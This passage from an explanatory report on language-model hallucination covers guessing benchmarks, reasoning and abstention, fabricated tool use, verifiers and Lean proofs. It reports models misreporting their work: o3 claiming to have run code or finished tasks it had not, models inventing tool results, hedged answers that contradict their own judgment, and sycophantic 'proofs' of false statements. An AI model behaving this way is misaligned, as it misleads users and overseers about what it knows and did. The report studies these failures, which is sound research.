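Grouping by meaning can also go wrong. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" on one try and "1 October 1998" on others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Long texts need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. For biographies by GPT-4, the team split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking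 GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test a version of the same idea that needs less compute, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. It has the same weakness, since the model does not abstain when it makes the same error twice.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark of obscure but useful facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models cannot search the web. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a model that guesses is also ignoring an instruction.

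A grading model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. A rate of 60% therefore does not mean that 60% of the model's answers are wrong.

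Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates for November 2026 of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Yet only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered more of the questions correctly than Astra. Google's models guessed far less. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in October, up from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

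A model's rate can get worse as it learns more, even if it makes no additional errors. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had abstained on, it has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions, and the rate rises to 10/20, or 50%. Its users are better off, because it now gives 30 more correct answers and no more wrong ones.

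Actual results show the same effect. The table combines two models from the 2025 paper with Claude Fable 5.2 from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

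| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku but gives about half as many wrong answers, even though it was tested on harder questions. The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and abstained far more often, but by this measure the answers it gave were just as likely to be wrong.

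A model can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%. Declining nearly everything cannot explain Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, because in October it had the best net score of any model on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Models of similar overall ability can thus differ greatly in how often they guess, probably because of how their makers train them, since scoring on accuracy alone rewards guessing.

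### Judging correctly and answering vaguely

A model's answer may not make clear what is known and what is not, even when the model can tell the difference. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this with 40 research questions from papers a conference had just accepted. The papers appeared after the models' training, and reviewers had judged them new, so the right answer was that nobody had studied these questions before.

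Each model could search earlier papers, but not the one that answered the question. It first replied to a researcher's ordinary request to know whether the question had already been studied. Then, in a new session with the same papers, it had to give a yes-or-no judgment and a probability. Two other models labeled the replies to the ordinary request. A reply counted as plain only if it stated that the question was open and described earlier work consistently with that.

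| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |

The other answers rarely claimed outright that someone had studied the question. Most described it as open but said related work had covered most of it. For example, GPT-6 Sol told a researcher that a question had been studied "substantially, though your exact setting may still be open". In its separate judgment of whether the question had been studied, it answered no and put the probability of an earlier study at 30%.

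A model that answered "no" to everything would also score 100% on these 40 questions, so Zyskind used a second set that mixed studied and unstudied questions. The models' judgments were right 89% to 99% of the time, with both kinds of question weighted equally. When a paper had already answered a question and the model had that paper, its ordinary answer made that clear in at least 88% of cases. The vagueness is therefore specific to open questions.

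In 210 cases in the second set, a model put the probability of an earlier study at 10% or less. In 127 of those cases, its ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. Honest doubt may explain a hedged answer when that probability is 30%, but it is a less likely explanation at 10% or less.

The models also exaggerated how closely the papers they cited matched the question. Of 43 claims that a paper answered a new question almost completely, 34 were wrong. When the models checked those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims. A single closely related paper seems to trigger much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the general topic, GPT-6 Astra's hedged answers fell from 70% to 18%. Its yes-or-no judgments hardly changed.

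Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps between judgment and answer. The correlation between capability and the size of the gap was 0.81. Stronger models remember more of the related literature, but the correlation remained after accounting for this, and Zyskind does not establish what causes it.

Because of this gap, a poor answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to give a better one. The gap is an error of reporting, as defined at the start, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59. Tests that grade only ordinary answers cannot separate the two abilities, so AA-Omniscience cannot show whether a model that guesses has some internal sign that it is guessing.

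Penalizing wrong answers might not help either. A hedged answer that calls a question "partly studied" can mislead the reader while containing little that a grader could mark as false. To see what readers might conclude, Zyskind had other AI models read each answer and advise on the project. They recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work in 84% of cases when the answer was not plain, and in 23% when it was. They almost never recommended dropping the project. The experiment did not include human researchers, and most of the questions concern machine learning, where closely related papers are common.

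Telling the models to state their judgment first helped a little. When every model was given the same papers, the share of plain answers rose only from 52% to 63%, because the text that followed still made the question sound partly answered. A fixed template worked much better. It states the model's separate yes-or-no judgment, then uses the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves open. Plain answers rose to 92% across the six models, and from 8% to 95% for GPT-6 Astra with its original search results. But the template states the model's judgment just as plainly when it is wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly judged 15% of the new questions to be already studied when it used the shared papers.

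## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce fabrication?

A chain of thought lets a model detect its own uncertainty before it answers. It can check a sum, find that two dates conflict, or find that a question lacks a number it needs. But reinforcement learning on final answers may teach the model to produce a reply that looks complete regardless of what these checks find. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task" to earn a high reward.

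Experiments since 2025 have found both effects, partly because they measure different things. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining, and *e* the share of those answers that are wrong. The share of all questions that get a false answer is then

$$h = a \times e.$$

Reasoning can lower *e*, the share of answers that are wrong, by helping the model find the right answer. It can also raise *a*, the share of questions the model answers, by making the model more willing to answer. A test with only unanswerable questions can detect only changes in *a*, because every answer is wrong and *e* is always 1. If the model must answer every question, *a* is always 1 and the test can detect only changes in *e*.

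### More answers, right and wrong

OpenAI tested its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on PersonQA, an internal test of publicly available facts about people. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI published these results in the models' system card, a report on their testing, in April 2025, and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced the figures.

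The table shows these results alongside some from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on SimpleQA, the test of short factual answers described earlier. In the last two columns, every reply is assumed to be right, wrong or an abstention.

| Test and model | Reasons first? | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: o1 | Yes | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
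| PersonQA: o3 | Yes | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA: o4-mini | Yes | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA: GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| SimpleQA: o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| SimpleQA: GPT-5 main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| SimpleQA: GPT-5 thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |

On PersonQA, o3 abstained much less often than o1. For every 100 questions, it gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26.

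Because o1 is also a reasoning model, the PersonQA results show only that one generation of reasoning models guessed more than the previous one. They don't show how a model without reasoning would have done, although they attracted attention as a sign that reasoning causes hallucination. Willison doubted that the change deserved "dozens of headlines" and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

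The SimpleQA results come closer to the right comparison. In both generations, the reasoning model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the model that answers directly, though the models in each pair probably differ in other ways. Reasoning may help a model recover a fact it learned, for instance by first recalling related facts, but it cannot supply one the model never learned.

### Questions with something missing

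*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows, and others leave out an essential detail. One of the latter is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given.

The team also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. For example, "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 15. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even without an outright refusal. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

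To isolate the effect of reasoning, the team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models often invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem.

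Longer reasoning did not make s1.1 better at abstaining either. The team stopped its chain of thought at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more tokens, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of mathematics questions and got worse on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

Tülu 3, a family of open models, provides further evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. Abstention got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness makes models give definite answers too readily. That fits the experiments described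 earlier, in which models stopped abstaining when abstention earned no more reward than a false answer.

The reasoning models sometimes detected the problem. Their chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Zyskind found a similar gap between private judgment and ordinary answers in models asked about new research.

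Doubt in a chain of thought is an unreliable sign that a question is unanswerable. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubt as abstention, precision fell because more of the counted abstentions were on answerable questions. The problem was worst for models such as s1.1, which was trained to write "Wait" and question its own work. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described when to abstain worked better, increasing abstention in both kinds of model without much loss of precision.

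### Tools that do not exist

An agent that lacks a tool can fabricate both the tool and its result. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this under two conditions, using requests based on 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark. In the first, the model has no tools, but the user asks it to use one by name. When asked to use get_restaurant_address to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

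In the second condition, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. It fails if it uses that tool, invents a relevant one or answers anyway. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, while another made its calls directly. Both versions otherwise had the same training data, reward and settings. The last two rows of the table show attempts to repair the reasoning version.

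| Version of the model | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason before calling | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

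The reasoning version hallucinated far more than the direct one. Yin and colleagues infer that the reasoning step is the main cause, but the reasoning version also learned much more from its training, which raised its score by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the direct version. Perhaps any model that learned to rely on tools so heavily would also call tools that don't exist. Comparing the two versions at the same score would help separate these explanations.

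A general loss of ability to follow instructions is an unlikely cause. The reasoning version's scores fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points on two tests of that ability, and its score on a test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

In the training tasks, the tools needed for the solution were always available, so the model never had a reason to say that one was missing. To test whether practice with tools caused the hallucination, the team trained the same model without tools on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems discussed earlier. Hallucination rose steadily both with and without tools. Yin and colleagues conclude that training on confident chains of reasoning teaches a general habit of filling gaps. However, every GSM8K problem also has an answer. Training on a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems, with a reward for recognizing the unsolvable ones, would show whether the habit comes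 from reasoning or from never having a reason to abstain.

The researchers also looked for a cause in the network's internal activity. Training on mathematics had changed this activity more on requests for tools than on mathematics problems, which suggested that the training had damaged the network's handling of tools as a side effect. But training on tool tasks, which produced the 90% and 100% hallucination rates, changed the activity by about the same amount on both kinds of input. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a full causal explanation.

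Existing models showed the same tendency, though usually to a much smaller degree. The two Qwen3 models below can run with or without reasoning, while DeepSeek and Kimi have separate versions for each.

| Model | No tool: without reasoning | No tool: with reasoning | Irrelevant tool: without reasoning | Irrelevant tool: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
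| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

With 296 requests, Qwen3-8B's increase from 4.1% to 5.4% amounts to four extra failures and could easily be chance. Its increase with an irrelevant tool amounts to 61 extra failures, which is unlikely to be chance. The failure rate also rises in every comparison in the paper. Still, the high rates with an irrelevant tool may be partly due to the prompt, which describes how to call functions until the model has a final answer but gives it no way to report that none of them will help.

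The two attempted remedies had limited success. Telling the model not to use tools it didn't have hardly changed its behavior. The other remedy, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer one over the other. The preferred reply reported a missing tool instead of inventing a result, and used an available tool instead of refusing. This reduced hallucination considerably, but the model lost nearly half of its gains on tool tasks and still hallucinated more than before its reasoning training.

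Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". They tested two remedies on one small model, which is not enough to establish that, and OpenAI's later models are evidence against it.

### When the answer can be worked out

Medical questions give the clearest evidence that reasoning helps. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven tasks. Three tasks test reasoning: judging whether a suggested answer is correct, recognizing that none of the listed options is right, and spotting nonsensical questions. The other four depend mainly on recall, because the model has to match medical papers with their titles, links or database numbers.

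The chain-of-thought prompt added only "Let's think step by step" to each question. It significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, after a correction for the number of comparisons. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models tested, rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

General models also did better than medical ones. A median of 76.6% of their responses were free of hallucination, compared with 51.3% for the medical models. The paper takes this as evidence that broad knowledge and strong reasoning protect against hallucination better than specialized training does. But the general models were also newer and more capable overall, so the comparison cannot show which of their advantages mattered.

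The study defines hallucination broadly, as any false, illogical or unsupported output that could affect a clinical decision, so choosing the wrong option in a multiple-choice question can count. By that definition, anything that makes a model more accurate also makes it hallucinate less. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, the tests also reward caution, because "none of the above" is sometimes the right answer and a model that works through the options and rejects them all can get full credit.

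Physicians who reviewed the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and the rest to other problems such as gaps in knowledge. For example, a model might attribute a symptom to a drug even though the symptom began before the patient took it. Writing out the reasoning gives a model a chance to catch such a mistake, but the physicians' finding shows that the chain of thought can also contain the error. Readers still have to check whether a plausible sequence of clinical steps is correct.

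The medical study also differed from *AbstentionBench* in what it changed. It asked models to think step by step, which affects how they answer one question, while *AbstentionBench* examined reasoning training, which changes a model's weights and can make it readier to answer everything. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because switching on reasoning in Qwen3, with no further training, also increased its misuse of tools. In those tests, though, reasoning could not make up for the missing tool, and the only good reply was to admit that it was missing. Without reasoning, Qwen3 usually did so when it had no tools at all.

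### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

OpenAI's o3 model was known for claiming to have done things it had not done. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported in 2025 that a prerelease version claimed to have run code when it had no way to run any. OpenAI later confirmed that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had finished tasks when it had not.

OpenAI tried to train this behavior out of GPT-5's reasoning model by giving it tasks it could not complete and rewarding it for saying so. Some were programming tasks made impossible by an obstacle such as a missing network connection. In others, the web browser or another tool returned errors, or OpenAI had removed something essential from the user's request, such as an image.

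One later test used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. According to OpenAI, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The system card includes this test with three others. For *AbstentionBench*, the table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which the model failed to abstain.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking | Reduction |
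|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Programming tasks that cannot be completed | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| *AbstentionBench* | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. GPT-5 improved much less on the fourth, a broad collection of questions by outside researchers. Its training may therefore have taught it to recognize particular obstacles, such as a missing image or a broken browser, more than unanswerable questions in general. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new rewards.

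The gains extended to ordinary use. In a large sample of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI classed 4.8% of o3's replies as deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. With web access, GPT-5's reasoning model also gave 78% fewer replies containing a major factual error than o3 did. A language model graded these replies, and human reviewers agreed with 75% of the judgments of individual claims they checked, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

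GPT-5 was both more capable than o3 and more honest about its failures, which is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between capability and honesty. Yin and colleagues first trained their model to use tools, then trained it to be honest. OpenAI rewarded honesty on the kinds of tasks where earlier models had learned to bluff. A model trained this way can learn when to call a tool and when to say that it can't do the task.

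### Testing the effect in current models

The GPT-5 results are more than a year old, and companies do not always publish what is needed to repeat the comparison. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a note in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra saying that each score is "the maximum at any effort", so readers cannot tell from these scores whether more reasoning helped or hurt. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also told Fortune that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not always properly explain how the company ran its tests. The AA-Omniscience rates given earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol have a similar limitation because both come from runs at maximum effort.

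A direct test would put the same questions to one model at every level of reasoning effort and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The questions should include problems the model can work out, facts it must recall, and questions nobody can answer. On current evidence, more reasoning should clearly reduce errors on the problems and may help somewhat with recall. On the unanswerable questions, the result probably depends on whether training ever rewarded the model for saying that a question can't be answered.

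## How far do outside checks make the output reliable?

If a model responds that it can't answer, the user avoids a false statement but still has no answer. A verifier, a program or person that checks the output independently of the model, makes it possible to discard wrong answers and keep trying until a right one appears.

Outside checks work because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Splitting 8,633 into two smaller factors may mean trying two dozen primes, up to 89, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The checker can be a simple program that can't find answers itself, and unlike a language model, it doesn't become less accurate over a long task. Some tasks lack this advantage. Any chess program can tell whether a move is legal, but confirming that it is the best move takes about as much work as finding it.

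### Proposing and rejecting

In a generate-and-verify loop, the model proposes an answer, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again after each rejection. Suppose that only 5% of a model's proposals are correct, that its tries are independent, and that the verifier never makes a mistake. The chance that at least one of 90 tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{90} \approx 0.99.$$

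In the other 1% of cases, the system returns nothing, so its user never receives a wrong answer. Real tries are not fully independent, and a model that lacks a key idea may fail all 90 times.

Small flaws in the verifier matter more than one might expect. Suppose it accepts every correct proposal but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 proposals, 500 are correct and 9,500 are wrong, so it accepts 500 correct answers and 95 wrong ones. About 16% of the accepted answers (95/595) are therefore wrong. In general, if a share *p* of proposals is correct and the verifier accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

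$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + p}.$$

More tries do not reduce this share. They only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something.

| Correct proposals | Wrong among accepted, if *f* = 1% | Wrong among accepted, if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, where almost every proposal is wrong. Adding a second check with the same 1% error rate would cut the 16% to about 0.2%, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The same condition applied to voting on each move of the Tower of Hanoi.

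In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a loop of this kind for planning, called LLM-Modulo. A language model drafts a plan, and separate programs check it, for instance by confirming that each action is possible at that point in the plan. The programs send back the errors they find, and the model revises the plan. If they catch every error, no faulty plan gets through, however often the model makes mistakes. But the programs can check only the requirements that someone has written down. If no one has recorded that a customer is away on Fridays, a delivery schedule that sends a truck there on a Friday can pass every check.

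### Proofs written in English

A mathematical proof in ordinary language has no mechanical verifier, so a qualified person has to read it. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each. Two experts marked every solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42. The best model scored 12.6, and seven of the eleven scored 2 or less.

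The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Human contestants usually know whether they have, but the graders noted only two clear admissions of failure by the models, both by o3 on the same problem. The most common errors were unjustified steps in the logic, and o3-mini often dismissed essential steps as "trivial". Training that rewards boxed final answers also affected the output. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number solves problem 5, but then boxed only the number 2 as its final answer.

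The team also asked three models to grade the solutions. Each grader had the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

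o3-mini gave QwQ's proofs the highest scores, although human graders gave them almost no credit. A loop that used o3-mini as its verifier would have accepted many bad proofs. o4-mini's scores were closer to the human ones, but they favored proofs by models from OpenAI, its developer.

The scores are long out of date, since reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) a few months later. But Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) found in *BrokenMath* that better models still write convincing proofs of false statements. They took problems from 2025 competitions and had a model turn each one into a plausible but false statement. For example, a question that asked for the difference between two areas became a request to show that the difference is 40. After a former IMO medalist reviewed the changes, 501 problems remained.

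Even GPT-5, which did best, offered a proof for 28.5% of the false statements, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that call for a written proof, GPT-5 "proved" 21% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it could not. Users are therefore more likely to get a false proof when the problem is hard, which is also when they are less able to spot the mistake.

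Lack of ability does not fully explain the failures. The small model Qwen3-4B tried to prove 55.5% of the false statements, yet it correctly disproved the vast majority when asked to. Petrov and colleagues conclude that the model was deferring to the user, a tendency known as sycophancy. A user who is unsure of a statement could ask for a proof and a disproof in separate conversations. If the model supplies both, at least one is wrong, though the user still has to find out which.

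*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test, BrokenArXiv, that applies the same idea to research mathematics. It asks models to prove claims that a recent paper has refuted, such as a conjecture with a new counterexample. The test is meant to measure honesty, because checking proofs written by language models has become one of the main bottlenecks in using them for research. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026, when it ran an internal model on ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

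### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean removes much of this difficulty. Its kernel, the part that does the checking, goes through an argument in very basic steps, so it makes no difference how persuasive the argument sounds or who wrote it.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. A wave can become extremely concentrated, but according to the conjecture this lasts only briefly, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles two other well-known conjectures that follow from it. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day.

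A proof can be correct before anyone understands it. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organize groups to study the new results.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, describes several levels of Lean check. In everyday use, a mark beside a theorem means the kernel has accepted a proof of it from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the project. But an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and if the gap is in an earlier theorem, the mark still appears. Listing the axioms behind the theorem exposes the gap. The strictest check uses comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment and confirms that it proves a statement stored in a separate, trusted file.

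The manual recommends the strictest check for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. It also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. A model pushed to get a proof accepted could exploit a loophole even without intending to deceive.

Even then, users must trust Lean's logic, its kernel and the tool. They must also trust that the formal statement means what its author intended, which no proof checker can confirm. Suppose someone tries to formalize Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is now trivial, because every even number above 2 is the sum of 1 and another odd number. Lean will accept a proof of it, but that proof doesn't establish Goldbach's conjecture.

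### A smaller theorem than the paper's

A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper it accompanies. Together with the smoothing proof, OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns satisfiability problems with *n* variables in which each condition involves at most three of them. It holds that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. The OpenAI model found an algorithm that grows more slowly. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, compares the running time in the paper with the one in the Lean theorem. Leaving out less important factors, they are

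$$\text{paper: } 2^{O\left(n\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}, \qquad \text{Lean: } 2^{O\left(n\,\frac{(\log\log n)^2}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}.$$

In both cases the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so either result refutes the hypothesis. Lean confirms that the hypothesis is false, but it doesn't confirm the faster running time in the paper.

The gap was wider in December 2026, when OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere can be matched to it by a correspondence that is smooth in both directions. One exception is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof that an exception exists. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exceptions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026)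 explains that the formal theorem does not cover this claim. The Lean proof also uses a different method from the main paper, so it settles the conjecture without checking that paper's argument.

Many results have no formal proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised to add more Lean versions as it obtained them, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a count of 372 results four days later, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research mathematics. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

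The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so these results represent roughly 9% of its attempts. Suppose that 9% of attempts on problems this hard are correct, and that a human referee wrongly approves 1% of the incorrect ones. By the formula above, about 9% of the approved results would be wrong. The same referee might be reliable enough for papers by established mathematicians, because most of those are correct before review.

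Translating proofs into Lean used to be slow and demanding, and models were bad at it until recently. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks in May 2026 was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts agreed that they had succeeded. By November, the same job took 30 hours. Formalizing proofs also reveals human mistakes. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

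As translation becomes routine, people can spend less time reading proofs and more time checking definitions and statements. This is much less work, since a theorem with millions of lines of proof may have a statement that fits on a page. It still takes an expert, because a subtly wrong definition can look reasonable.

### Asking the model to check itself

Most users have no formal verifier, and the simplest substitute is to ask the model to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this without giving the models any outside feedback. The models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after the review.

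A review can lower a model's score because it can change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. If the review fixes 5 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, the score falls to 77. A more accurate model has more right answers that a review could spoil.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and reasoning models have since learned to check their work as they go, but weaknesses remained in 2025. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot", in which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when someone else presents them. In the running-total experiments described earlier, telling Qwen3 reasoning models to recheck each total also barely helped.

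Self-checks seem to work better when they are narrow and separate from the original answer. In Zyskind's tests, models usually rejected their own exaggerated claims about earlier papers when they checked each paper separately. In a separate check, the model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with, but it can still repeat a false claim it learned in training.

### Running the code

Trying to run a program is a better test than rereading it, because it exposes many errors that a model might overlook, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

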